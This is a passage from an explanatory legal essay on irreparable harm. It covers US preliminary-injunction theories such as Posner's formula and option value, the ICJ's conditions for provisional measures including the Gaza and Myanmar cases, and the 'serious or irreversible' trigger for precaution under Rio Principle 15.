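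*eBay* added to the confusion by listing irreparable injury and inadequate legal remedies as separate requirements, which most scholars think are the same thing. Gene Shreve is an exception. Shreve (1992), a review of Laycock's book, disputes the rule's death in its title, *The Premature Burial of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, and Shreve had tried to separate the two requirements in an article nine years earlier. As Bray describes it, Shreve thought that adequacy depended on whether the plaintiff could fairly have asked for something less burdensome, such as damages, while irreparable injury depended on whether other proceedings, including criminal ones, would roughly repair the harm. *Monsanto* fits this distinction quite well. The growers could seek an injunction later, but that is not a "legal" remedy, so only the irreparable-injury requirement could count it against them.

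Shreve's distinction makes the *eBay* test less redundant, but it does not help a judge identify which kind of loss is at stake, and the choice between an injunction and a bond depends on the kind of loss. Refusals based on deference or hardship have little to do with whether a later judgment could repair the loss. Laycock's complaint that "irreparable" is a code phrase is therefore easier to defend after *eBay* and *Monsanto* than his claim that the rule is dead.

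The critics do not object to protecting things that nobody can restore. Sidak limits his argument to commercial disputes, and Laycock would make permanent injunctions easier to justify. If courts followed Laycock, a plaintiff who had proved that a logging permit was illegal would not also have to prove irreparable injury before a judge could stop the logging.

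## Weighing a loss that cannot be undone

Laycock and most of his critics accept that an irreparable loss deserves extra weight before trial, when the judge does not yet know who is right. They say less about why, or how much. Under one theory, the judge should choose the ruling that would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong. Under another, a preliminary injunction is a way to gain time, and the judge should consider how valuable that time is.

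### Choosing the cheaper mistake

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf complained of a "dizzying diversity of formulations" for preliminary injunctions, as Griffin (2010) recounts in *Litigating the Contours of Constitutionality*. Leubsdorf thought courts had so many tests because they had no coherent theory of what the injunctions were for. He based his own theory on the fact that a judge who rules before trial will sometimes be wrong. Wrongly refusing an injunction causes the plaintiff a loss that the law should have prevented, and wrongly granting one does the same to the defendant. Because the final judgment can repair part of that loss, he argued that the judge should minimize the expected loss that it cannot repair.

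Judge Richard Posner turned this into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). A small manufacturer of surgical staplers had an exclusive contract with the world's largest distributor of medical supplies. The contract renewed automatically unless the distributor ended it. The day after the deadline for ending it, the manufacturer announced that it was treating the contract as over, and it soon told dealers that the distributor no longer represented it. A trial judge ordered the manufacturer to respect the contract until trial, and the manufacturer appealed. By then it had filed for bankruptcy, so a later award of damages to the distributor might have been worth very little.

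Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge adds any harm to third parties to the side where it belongs. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Posner called the formula a distillation of the usual four-part test and said he did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket".

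Suppose two neighbours disagree about who owns an old oak. One is about to fell it, and the other, who has a 30% chance of proving at trial that it is hers, seeks an injunction to stop him until then. She would lose 100 units of value if her tree were felled, and he would lose 20, which nobody would repay, if he had to wait for the trial. The expected loss from wrongly refusing the injunction is 0.3 × 100, or 30, and the expected loss from wrongly granting it is 0.7 × 20, or 14. The judge should therefore grant the injunction, even though the plaintiff will probably lose at trial.

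A court that requires a likely win would refuse the injunction. Griffin cites a 2008 appeals-court ruling in which the court observed that phrases such as "likely to prevail" have traditionally meant a chance above 50%. Under the strict courts' reading of *Winter*, the owner of the oak would fail on the merits, and she would lose however large her harm. This result fits poorly with the theory's reputation. In 2001 the legal scholar Thomas Lee called it the "triumphant, dominant theory" of preliminary injunctions, and Brooks reports that one state has expressly adopted the formula.

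One objection is that judges do not have these numbers. Laycock, in a passage Bray quotes, argues that the numbers do not exist even in theory, because "irreparable harm" covers a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and a single figure hides that range. He would have judges use descriptions instead, such as a strong or weak case and severe or slight harm.

Laycock is right about the inputs, but the formula often requires less precision than it seems to. If the harms are 100 to the plaintiff and 20 to the defendant, granting the injunction is better whenever the plaintiff's chance of winning (P) is above about 17%, so the judge does not have to know whether it is 30% or 45%. If the harms were 100 and 90, the cut-off would be about 47%, and a rough guess could easily lead to the wrong ruling. But a small error in P would do little extra harm on average, because the two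 rulings are almost equally good near the cut-off.

Estimating the relative size of the harms is a bigger problem. Nobody has established that the oak is worth 100, and a judge who values trees highly could set it at 500. At that value, a 4% chance of winning would be enough.

### Gains that no later ruling can take back

The formula counts only losses. Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that a mistaken ruling can also give one party a gain that no court can later remove, and that judges should count such gains too. His example is a patent on a chemical process that reduces mutations in certain animal cells. The process has no medical use yet, but the patent's owner hopes to develop one, and a rival has started work on a similar process.

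If the judge wrongly lets the rival continue, the rival gets a head start it had no right to. It may also keep investing in research it will have to abandon, and it has less reason to look for a method that avoids the patent. A wrongful injunction gives the patent owner an undeserved period without competition. If such gains are common, they encourage other patent owners to bring weak cases.

These gains can change the result. Suppose the chance is still 30% and the harms are still 100 and 20, but a wrongful injunction would also let the plaintiff keep 30 in profits. If the judge gives those profits full weight, the expected cost of wrongly granting the injunction rises to 0.7 × 50, or 35. The expected cost of wrongly refusing it is still 0.3 × 100, or 30, so she should refuse.

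Lichtman does not claim that every gain deserves full weight, and he expects critics to say that he is counting the same wrong twice. That criticism is fair when an infringer's profit comes entirely from sales taken from the patent owner. It is less persuasive for his cell process, which has no product to sell. Still, judges already struggle to estimate two harms, and his approach would require them to estimate up to two gains as well. The party who stands to gain also has every reason to understate those gains.

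### Paying to keep a choice open

The second theory comes from economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher considered development that would destroy a natural area. The papers showed that comparing today's expected costs and benefits can make an irreversible project look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should take this value into account.

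Suppose a government is considering a dam that would gain 60 or lose 50, with equal probability. Building now gains 5 on average, which is better than never building. A one-year survey would reveal which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain from the dam by 10. If the survey is favourable, the government builds and gains 50. Otherwise it does not build, and loses nothing. Waiting therefore gains 25 on average.

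| Choice | If the dam would succeed | If the dam would fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +60 | −50 | +5 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | +50 | 0 | +25 |
| Build now, if removing a failed dam would undo the whole loss at no cost | +60 | 0 | +30 |

The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If the government could undo a failed dam completely and for free, it would do best to build at once and learn from the dam itself, avoiding the cost of a delay.

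Building now is sometimes the better choice, even for a permanent project. If the delay cost 50 instead of 10, a favourable survey would leave a gain of only 10, and waiting would gain 5 on average, the same as building now. At any higher cost, the government should build now. It should also build now if the survey would reveal nothing, because it would face the same gamble a year later and be 10 worse off.

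Most real surveys fall in between. If this one were right 80% of the time, waiting would gain 14 on average, which is still better than building now. At 60%, waiting would gain only 3, which is worse. The survey has to be right about 64% of the time to justify waiting, so a delay during which nobody learns much is hard to defend on these grounds.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned the idea of option value into a legal rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible loss and do not know how large or likely it is should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In a 2017 article, Sunstein uses the same reasoning to explain irreparable harm in the law of injunctions. On this view, a court accepts the burden of an injunction to keep the option of preventing the loss while it learns more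 at trial.

Sunstein's argument fits the oak very well. Delaying the neighbour costs 20, but the court can still save the tree if its owner wins. The argument doesn't explain why courts also protect people whose opponents are about to run out of money, but Sunstein doesn't claim that it explains every irreparable harm. He says only that paying for the option makes sense "in many settings".

His principle is harder to apply when waiting also causes permanent losses. A regulator who suspends a vaccine to study its side effects can approve it later, but any deaths from the disease in the meantime are permanent. The principle then gives a reason to avoid both suspending the vaccine and keeping it in use, so the regulator still has to compare the losses.

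Officials often lack probabilities here too, but a rough estimate is again often enough. In the dam example, waiting is better unless the chance of success is above about 83%, so officials would not need to know that it was exactly 50%. They would need to know how much they were likely to learn from the survey, which is hard to judge in advance. Courts have a small advantage over regulators because a trial is meant to produce evidence and usually has a rough date. However, a trial may not resolve the most important question. For example, a lawsuit over a missing environmental study may establish only whether the agency had to write it.

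### Can judges ignore the size of the harm?

Brooks wants courts to keep the "irreparable" part of the irreparable harm standard and drop the "harm" part. He starts with a January 2022 Supreme Court ruling on a federal rule requiring employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. Employers and states said the rule would cost billions of dollars, and the government said it would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court concluded that the rule was unlawful and suspended it, adding that it was "not our role to weigh such tradeoffs".

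He thinks that judges should refuse to weigh such harms even when they are unsure of the law. Legislators have already decided which harms to prevent, so a judge who weighs them again is either counting them twice or replacing the law with her own policy. He illustrates this with *Comanche Nation v. United States*, in which the Comanches tried to stop another tribe from opening a casino. The case depended on a treaty and some regulations, which the court said deserved "more deliberate consideration" later. It granted a preliminary injunction anyway, because it thought the risk of crime and the Comanches' loss of authority outweighed the other tribe's lost income, even though those considerations might have had no bearing on the final judgment.

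Because the court can reconsider a preliminary ruling, Brooks would have the judge estimate how much of each ruling's effects would be permanent by the time of the final decision. She should choose ruling A over ruling B if:

p × ΩB > (1 − p) × ΩA

Here p is the probability that A will prove right after a full hearing. ΩA and ΩB are the shares of each ruling's effects that nobody could reverse by then.

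His main example is a prisoner who raises a new argument against the death penalty shortly before his execution. The judge thinks the argument has a 40% chance of succeeding after a year of further evidence. Over that year, only about 5% of the effects of a stay would be permanent, mostly prison costs and a tiny risk of escape, compared with 100% of the effects of refusing one. Multiplying each share by the chance that the decision is wrong gives 0.4 × 100% = 40% for refusing and 0.6 × 5% = 3% for granting, so the judge should grant the stay, and she can reach that decision without estimating how bad a wrongful execution would be.

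When the two shares are equal, they cancel out, and the judge decides who is more likely to be right. The shares are equal if the effects of both rulings build up steadily, as in a dispute over a resident who kept a 575-pound bear called Yogi near his neighbours. Depending on the ruling, each extra month meant more fear for the neighbours or more time without Yogi for his owner. The shares are also equal when the preliminary ruling effectively settles the whole case, as when protesters want to demonstrate next week and the police plan to stop them.

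Brooks's test works well for the execution but badly for the oak. Suppose the neighbour's loss of 20 is as permanent as the loss of the tree, perhaps because he would miss his only chance to sell the land. Both shares are then 100%. The plaintiff has a 30% chance of being right and the neighbour has a 70% chance, so under Brooks's test the judge should let the neighbour fell the tree. Posner's formula gives the opposite answer because the plaintiff stands to lose five times as much.

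Brooks gets his result by assuming that every departure from the law is equally bad. But courts award larger damages for larger losses. The assumption is even less convincing for the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study but does not set a value on a forest, so a judge who considers that value is not double-counting something Congress has already weighed.

Brooks also has trouble keeping the size of harms out of his own test. The 5% in the execution example depends on how much the costs of prison matter compared with a person's death, and he admits that this comparison "calls for a value judgment".

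His test is also vulnerable to the objection about probabilities, because in the cases where it is simplest, the result depends entirely on predicting the merits. Brooks replies that judges are often unsure even after a trial and still have to decide, and that missing facts make it just as hard to compare harms. Judge Mosman disagreed with the second point in *Cottrell*, the Ninth Circuit logging case. In a separate opinion that Bray quotes, he noted both sides agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged without an injunction, although they disagreed about its effect on the forest. But on the merits, he thought parties at this stage are often "mostly guessing" about important facts.

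### Preserving options is only one use of an early ruling

Bray agrees that courts should worry about losing their options, but he argues that this is only one of three functions of a preliminary injunction. Another is to preview the judge's decision. If she says a patent claim looks weak, the parties may settle instead of paying for a trial. The third function is to accelerate a decision the judge already knows she will make, so that the winner does not suffer through the delay.

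Previewing and accelerating both depend on predicting the merits accurately. That may be realistic in a dispute over an ordinary clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor, where earlier cases have settled the law, but much less so for a new regulation that has not taken effect. Bray also notes that the evidence on settlement is mixed, and one economic model suggests that granting an injunction makes settlement less likely. He sees no need to use preliminary injunctions to accelerate decisions, because a judge can hold the trial sooner.

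A judge who wants to preserve options instead asks which final remedy the court might lose, what that remedy is worth, and how likely the court is to need it. She then considers the irreparable harm the injunction would cause, excluding any that a bond would cover. This is close to Posner's formula, since the court needs the remedy only if the plaintiff wins. Bray's main addition is that judges should learn as the case proceeds, by granting shorter injunctions and asking the parties to propose milestones that would justify reconsidering them.

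The chance to learn what a new regulation does can also be a reason to limit an injunction. Nobody knows its exact effects until it applies to someone, so Bray suggests protecting only the plaintiff and letting the government enforce the regulation against others. This makes sense if the effects are modest or temporary, but it is a poor way to learn whether a permit would destroy the last population of a rare plant, because that loss would be permanent.

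Of the proposals here, Bray's is best suited to judges who lack reliable probabilities. He would have them use the merits mainly to reject claims that raise no serious question, and otherwise look for an order that is "good enough". The owner of the oak, with her 30% chance, would probably pass that first test. The judge would still need a rough idea of her odds, because they affect how likely the court is to need the option of saving the tree.

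Bray's approach also relies on judges changing their minds. He acknowledges that this is difficult once a judge has publicly predicted the result, which is one reason he wants the merits to play a smaller part. But courts that read *Winter* strictly cannot adopt his filter on their own.

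## Provisional measures in international courts

States that sue each other often wait longer for a ruling than private plaintiffs do. In November 2019, The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main judicial body of the United Nations, and it received its judgment in November 2026. The ICJ can order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights until the final judgment. Article 41 of its Statute allows this "if it considers that circumstances so require" but does not define those circumstances.

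### *LaGrand* and the duty to obey

Until 2001, lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey the ICJ's provisional measures. The English text of Article 41 gives the court power to "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds more like advice than a command. The French text differs.

The *LaGrand* case established that the ICJ's provisional measures are binding. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death, and the American authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. When Germany went to the ICJ in March 1999, one brother had already been executed and the other, Walter LaGrand, was due to be executed in about a day. Without holding a hearing, the court ordered the United States to take all measures to keep him alive until it had ruled, but Arizona executed him the same day.

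In 2001, after LaGrand had been executed, the ICJ held for the first time that its provisional measures are binding, and found that the United States had breached them. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) describes how this made some judges more cautious, because a binding order restricts a government before anyone has proved a case against it. In a 2008 dispute between Georgia and Russia, seven dissenting judges wrote that the Court now had to be "all the more vigilant" in checking that the conditions for provisional measures were met.

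### The five conditions

The ICJ built its test gradually, and its recent orders usually list five conditions, all of which the applicant must meet.

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, often by joining a treaty that sends disputes there. It can't settle every argument about consent in a few weeks, so for provisional measures it requires only prima facie jurisdiction, meaning a basis that looks sufficient at first sight. Quazi Omar Foysal's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) dates this condition to 1972, when Britain and Germany sued Iceland over fishing. A request can fail this condition even when the allegations are grave. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur. The Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention without accepting the clause that gives the ICJ jurisdiction, so the judges refused measures and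 removed the case from their list.

The applicant must also show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible. The ICJ introduced this condition in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009), in which Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, under the Convention against Torture. The judges found Belgium's rights plausible because they rested on "a possible interpretation" of the treaty, which is an easy standard to meet. But they denied Belgium's request for provisional measures because Senegal had promised not to let Habré leave while the case was pending, and they saw no urgent risk of irreparable harm.

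The measures must be linked to those rights. A state that sues over a polluted river, for example, cannot use the case to stop its neighbour from building a prison. Foysal traces this condition to a 2007 order about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. Saengkrai and Yüksel date its first clear statement to 2008, and they accept an argument that the condition adds little. That argument is plausible, because a measure with no link to the rights could hardly protect them.

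The applicant must then show a risk of irreparable prejudice, the ICJ's term for irreparable harm to its rights. The ICJ uses "irreparable" loosely, mainly to mean that protecting a right is much better than paying for its loss. In its judgment against Myanmar, it ordered the government to let the Rohingya, the persecuted minority in the case, return home, and to pay compensation wherever restitution is impossible, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The ICJ will therefore award money in a final judgment for the kind of loss it calls irreparable when deciding on provisional measures.

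Finally, the risk must be urgent, meaning real and imminent. Foysal traces both urgency and irreparable prejudice to *Finland v. Denmark* (1991), although Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* finds a requirement of irreparable harm in the ICJ's first provisional measures order, from 1951. In the 1991 case, Denmark was building a bridge that would have blocked tall Finnish-built drilling rigs from leaving the Baltic. The judges refused to order provisional measures because the bridge would not close the channel before they could decide the case. Even permanent harm does not meet this condition if it would begin only after the judgment.

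Unlike the American four-factor test, this list has no separate step for the balance of hardships or the public interest. The respondent's main protection against a baseless claim is the plausibility condition, which is partly why judges argue about it so much.

### Two cases about Gaza

South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023, and the ICJ ordered provisional measures on 26 January 2024. Both states had joined the Convention, and its disputes clause gave the court prima facie jurisdiction. South Africa was not a victim of the alleged acts, but the court accepted, as it had in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, that any party to the Convention may sue another for breaking it. The court found that the Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that this right faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice. It did not decide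 whether Israel was committing genocide.

The ICJ's order required Israel to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocide and to punish incitement to it. Israel also had to let basic services and humanitarian aid into Gaza and preserve evidence, as Alexianu (2024) explains in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*. Aid is relevant because the Genocide Convention's definition of genocide includes deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy a group. No more than two of the 17 judges voted against any of the measures.

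The January order did not explicitly require Israel to stop fighting, but in May 2024 the ICJ ordered it to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza. An Israeli government spokesperson said the operation would continue, according to India Today NE's *International Court of Justice orders Israel to halt assault on Gaza's Rafah*. The May order referred to military action that could create living conditions capable of destroying the Palestinian group, and the judges disagreed about how much fighting it still allowed.

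These measures may remain in force for years. allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case Against Israel* gives May 2029 as the deadline for Israel's last written pleading, and Israel now disputes the ICJ's jurisdiction. Orders that the judges made within weeks could therefore bind Israel for more than five years before the ICJ decides whether it has jurisdiction.

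Nicaragua relied on the ruling when it asked the ICJ for provisional measures against Germany. A party to the Genocide Convention has to do what it can to prevent genocide once it learns of a serious risk, and Nicaragua argued that Germany was violating this duty by supplying arms to Israel. The ICJ refused the request on 30 April 2024.

In *Nicaragua v. Germany*, the judges noted Germany's account of its arms exports, which had fallen sharply, and concluded that the circumstances did not require measures, without working through the five conditions. Some of them explained separately that there was no urgent risk of irreparable harm. Conditions in Gaza had not improved since January, so they presumably meant that Germany's own exports were not creating such a risk. This distinction is sensible, but the order does not state it. A few weeks later, in a dispute between Mexico and Ecuador, Judge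 Nolte wrote that he hoped this lack of reasoning would be exceptional (*Declaration of Judge Nolte*).

Nicaragua's case continued after the refusal, and in September 2026 Germany asked the ICJ to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026).

### Can states predict the result?

One of critics' two main complaints about the test is that the meaning of "plausible" is unclear. *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* (Lando, 2018) shows that the condition originally concerned whether the applicant's rights might exist. The ICJ later began to ask also whether the respondent might have breached them, which requires some evidence. Its 2020 order against Myanmar, for example, relied on UN reports of atrocities. But in a 2023 torture case against Syria, the court again considered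 only the legal basis of the right, and treated Syria's complaint about missing evidence as a matter of risk and urgency. Saengkrai and Yüksel conclude that applicants should bring evidence to be safe.

A low threshold is easier to defend when evidence is hard to get. A state alleging genocide during a war cannot yet have a full record, and a demanding test would be hardest to meet where the danger was greatest. It would also push judges towards deciding the merits early. The 2020 provisional measures order against Myanmar was unanimous, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes, whereas the final finding of genocide passed by nine votes to six. For that finding, the judges had to be satisfied that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence.

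Beamguard still wants the ICJ to consistently require a right grounded in the treaty and a breach that is plausible on the facts. Her main example is Ukraine's second case against Russia. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but in 2024 it found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. The issue was whether the Genocide Convention covered those claims, so asking for more evidence would not have helped. A closer reading of the treaty might have, but that is difficult to do properly in a few weeks.

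The other complaint is that the ICJ no longer applies every condition in each case. After *Nicaragua v. Germany*, it refused Mexico's request for measures to protect its embassy in Ecuador, which police had raided, because Ecuador had promised to protect the building. The court did not consider jurisdiction, plausibility or the link between the rights claimed and the measures requested. In September 2025 it considered only plausibility when it refused a request by Equatorial Guinea, which wanted back property that France had confiscated. Foysal calls this a "pick and choose" approach and reports that several judges have criticised it.

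The ICJ reasons that an applicant must meet every condition, so it can refuse a request as soon as one condition fails. This is logical and saves time. Nolte objects that judges should not assess a dispute until they have found a basis for jurisdiction. He adds that if Mexico returned with an urgent request, the ICJ could hardly reject it for lack of jurisdiction without admitting that it should have done so the first time. Still, the ICJ took these shortcuts only when refusing requests, so no state was subject to an order that skipped a condition. The shortcuts mainly hurt states that want to know what to argue in future requests.

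The outcomes look more predictable than the reasoning. Saengkrai and Yüksel collected every request up to the end of 2024 and split each into the separate measures the state wanted. Of 252 measures, the ICJ granted 38 in full and 67 in part, and refused 135. It made no decision on the other 12, mostly because the states withdrew their cases. Saengkrai and Yüksel also compared the years before and after *LaGrand*.

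| | Before 2001 | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a state requested measures | 33 of 100 | 27 of 64 |
| Average number of measures requested in those cases | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Share of those cases in which the ICJ ordered at least one measure | 39.4% | 66.7% |

The ICJ could still have become more cautious despite the figures in the last row, because states now ask for about twice as many measures, and the court often grants some and trims or refuses the rest. The change is clearest in disputes that involve neither armed hostilities nor a threat to life, where the chance of the ICJ refusing a given measure rose by about 30 percentage points. In cases about threats to life outside armed conflict, that chance did not change significantly. The study cannot show that *LaGrand* caused any of this, and states that ask for more measures will have more of them refused even if the judges are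 no stricter. The study does suggest that what is at stake predicts the result better than the ICJ's definition of "plausible" does.

### What other courts ask for

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Like the ICJ, it can order measures to protect the parties' rights, but it can also order them to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Serious harm does not have to be irreparable, so damage to a fish stock that would take 20 years to recover could qualify. The tribunal also requires only that rights be "at least plausible", which Beamguard considers a lighter test than the ICJ's.

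The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999 show how the tribunal deals with weak evidence. Australia and New Zealand objected to an experimental fishing programme that Japan had started on its own. All three countries agreed that the tuna stock was severely depleted, but not on whether the extra fishing would endanger its recovery. The tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it ordered limits on the catch and told the parties to act with "prudence and caution". The environmental groups in *Winter*, who had to show that harm to whales was likely, would have had an easier task under this approach.

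The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states, mostly from individuals, and issues interim measures under Rule 39 of its rules. As revised in 2024, the rule reserves these measures for "exceptional circumstances" with an "imminent risk of irreparable harm" to a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. The test therefore depends almost entirely on urgency and the type of harm. Typical cases involve a deportation or an execution. Property and insolvency claims normally do not qualify, although American courts may treat a threatened bankruptcy as irreparable. Beamguard reports that the court rejected more than half of requests in 2024, compared with about a fifth in 2023. The stricter wording may have contributed, but the mix of requests can also change from year to year.

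Article 63(2) of the American Convention on Human Rights lets the Inter-American Court order provisional measures in cases of "extreme gravity and urgency" to avoid irreparable damage to persons. Gravity is a separate requirement, so the size of the harm matters as well as its nature, unlike in the Canadian definition of irreparable harm. Beamguard finds that, despite the article's strict-sounding wording, the Inter-American Court orders measures much more broadly than its European counterpart and sometimes uses them against systemic problems such as prison conditions. The court can also act before a case reaches it, at the request of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

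### When a state disobeys

It is hard to measure how often states comply with the ICJ's orders, partly because the orders can be vague. An order to take "all measures within its power" does not specify exactly what a government must do. Alexianu argues in a later article that scholars should judge provisional measures by how well they advance the ICJ's wider goals, not by compliance alone.

The ICJ can rule in its final judgment that a state breached provisional measures, even if that state wins on the underlying claim. In 2017, in Ukraine's first case against Russia, the ICJ ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Russia kept its ban. In 2024 the court held that Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination, but that Russia had violated the order. Saengkrai and Yüksel point out that this gives states a new reason to request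 measures. An applicant that expects the other side to disobey may need only a plausible right and an urgent risk to obtain a finding that its opponent broke international law.

This works only if the ICJ has jurisdiction over the case. In 2024, the court found that it lacked jurisdiction over much of Ukraine's second case, and it did not say whether Russia had breached the order to suspend the invasion. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* concludes that this order has probably lapsed. Some scholars argue that the ICJ could still rule on such breaches, because its power to order measures comes from its Statute and not from the parties' consent to the particular case.

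When an international court finds that a state has breached provisional measures, it usually only declares the breach. The ICJ refused to make Nicaragua pay Costa Rica's costs of seeking a second order, although Nicaragua's disobedience had made that order necessary. The European Union's Court of Justice, by contrast, threatened Poland with daily fines over logging in the Białowieża forest. The UN Security Council may enforce the ICJ's final judgments, but according to Human Rights Watch it has never used this power.

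In the Myanmar case, the judges tried closer supervision, requiring Myanmar to report every six months on its compliance. Their 2020 order came more than two years after the 2017 massacres, so it could protect only the surviving Rohingya and the evidence. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar notes in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the final judgment found a breach of the duty to preserve evidence, which the reports had not prevented.

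The ICJ has since tried to make such reports harder to ignore. In 2020 it created a committee of three judges to monitor compliance, and in December 2025 it amended its rules to make the reports public, as *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) describes. If a party objects, the judges can still decide to keep a report confidential.

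## "Serious or irreversible damage" as the trigger for precaution

The tribunal in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases limited a fishing programme without settling the science, but it could act only because two states had sued. Governments often face similar uncertainty when no one has sued. The best-known rule for them is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which they adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, by the Tasmanian judge Estcourt, traces the idea to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which emerged in Germany in the 1960s. The declaration is not binding, but many treaties and statutes now contain similar wording, and Germany's constitutional court used the phrase "serious or irreversible" in its 2021 climate ruling, *Neubauer*.

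### Principle 15 piece by piece

Principle 15 applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In that case, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Each of these phrases is open to interpretation.

Principle 15 requires only a threat of damage, which is a lower standard than the likely harm that *Winter* requires. A 5% chance of losing a fishery could well count as a threat, but the principle does not set a minimum probability or specify what evidence is needed to show a threat.

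Almost any threat would meet the requirement of uncertainty if the alternative is "full" certainty. Schuijers (2023), in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change*, calls full scientific certainty "essentially an oxymoron" because scientists do not present their findings that way. Some judges have responded by requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty.

"Cost-effective" could mean two things. Suppose a government can keep a pesticide out of a river with a strip of trees for $1 million or a treatment plant for $10 million. On a narrow reading, the government should choose the trees if they work as well as the plant. On a wider reading, it may refuse both if it thinks protecting the river isn't worth $1 million. The wider reading would allow governments to avoid most precautions by putting a low value on what those precautions would protect.

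The rule is also a double negative, so it forbids one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. A government goes against Principle 15 if it refuses to restrict the pesticide until scientists have proved that it kills fish, but arguably not if it accepts the risk because it cares more about farmers' incomes. This makes the rule easy to evade, because a government can often change its stated reason without changing its decision. Principle 15 does begin by telling states to apply the precautionary approach widely, but only "according to their capabilities".

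Article 3(3) of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, also from 1992, goes somewhat further. It says that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change before it bars scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing them. It deals with cost separately, saying that climate policies should achieve global benefits at the lowest possible cost. This favours the narrow reading, under which cost helps to choose between measures. However, although the convention is a binding treaty, it uses the weaker "should" where Principle 15 uses "shall".

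Both texts say serious "or" irreversible. An oil spill that closes a crab fishery for ten years does serious but reversible damage, while a quarry that destroys a fossil bed of minor interest does irreversible damage that is probably not serious. Read literally, "or" covers both. If it meant "and", the principle would cover neither, and would apply only to damage that is both serious and irreversible, such as the extinction of a species. People asking for precaution would also have to show that the damage would be permanent, which is particularly hard to predict when nobody has studied how well an ecosystem recovers.

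Under the literal reading, irreversible damage could trigger precaution even if it is minor, which is a problem because almost every building site destroys something permanently. Australian courts avoid this by excluding trivial harm, so irreversibility alone is not enough. It is also easy to replace "or" with "and" by mistake. Maddocks' *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), a law firm's article about an Australian road, quotes the "or" in the statute and then twice paraphrases the test as "serious and irreversible".

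### The phone mast in Cheltenham

The best-known judicial analysis of the trigger comes from a dispute over two antennas. The telecommunications company Telstra wanted to put them on the roof of the recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. The club agreed, but residents feared that the electromagnetic energy would damage their health. Hornsby Shire Council refused permission against its officers' advice, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) explains that the court could remake the council's decision in full, so it did not have to defer to the council.

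The planning statute listed the public interest among the matters a council had to consider, but not the precautionary principle. Chief Judge Preston held that the public interest included ecologically sustainable development, meaning development that does not compromise the needs of future generations. Precaution is one of the principles of sustainable development, so the council had to consider it where relevant.

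Preston then set out two "conditions precedent" that must both be met before the principle applies. There must be a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. If there is no considerable uncertainty, the decision-maker must still deal with the threat, but through ordinary preventive measures.

To judge whether damage would be serious or irreversible, Preston suggested looking at:

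- the size of the area under threat
- the magnitude of the effects on nature and people
- the value that people place on the threatened environment
- when the effects would begin and how long they would last
- whether anyone could manage them by available and acceptable means
- the level of public concern, and whether it has a rational and scientific basis
- whether anyone could reverse the effects, and how long that would take and what it would cost

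He treated reversibility as one factor among seven and gave none of them a fixed weight. In practice, this makes "serious" and "irreversible" harder to separate, since damage that would take longer or cost more to reverse also looks more serious. Someone who can show that damage would be permanent but small still has reason to argue that the word "or" makes irreversibility enough on its own.

Preston assessed the uncertainty condition by looking at how much evidence of harm there was, what kind of uncertainty it left, and whether anyone could reduce that uncertainty at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. The last factor is close to the idea of option value.

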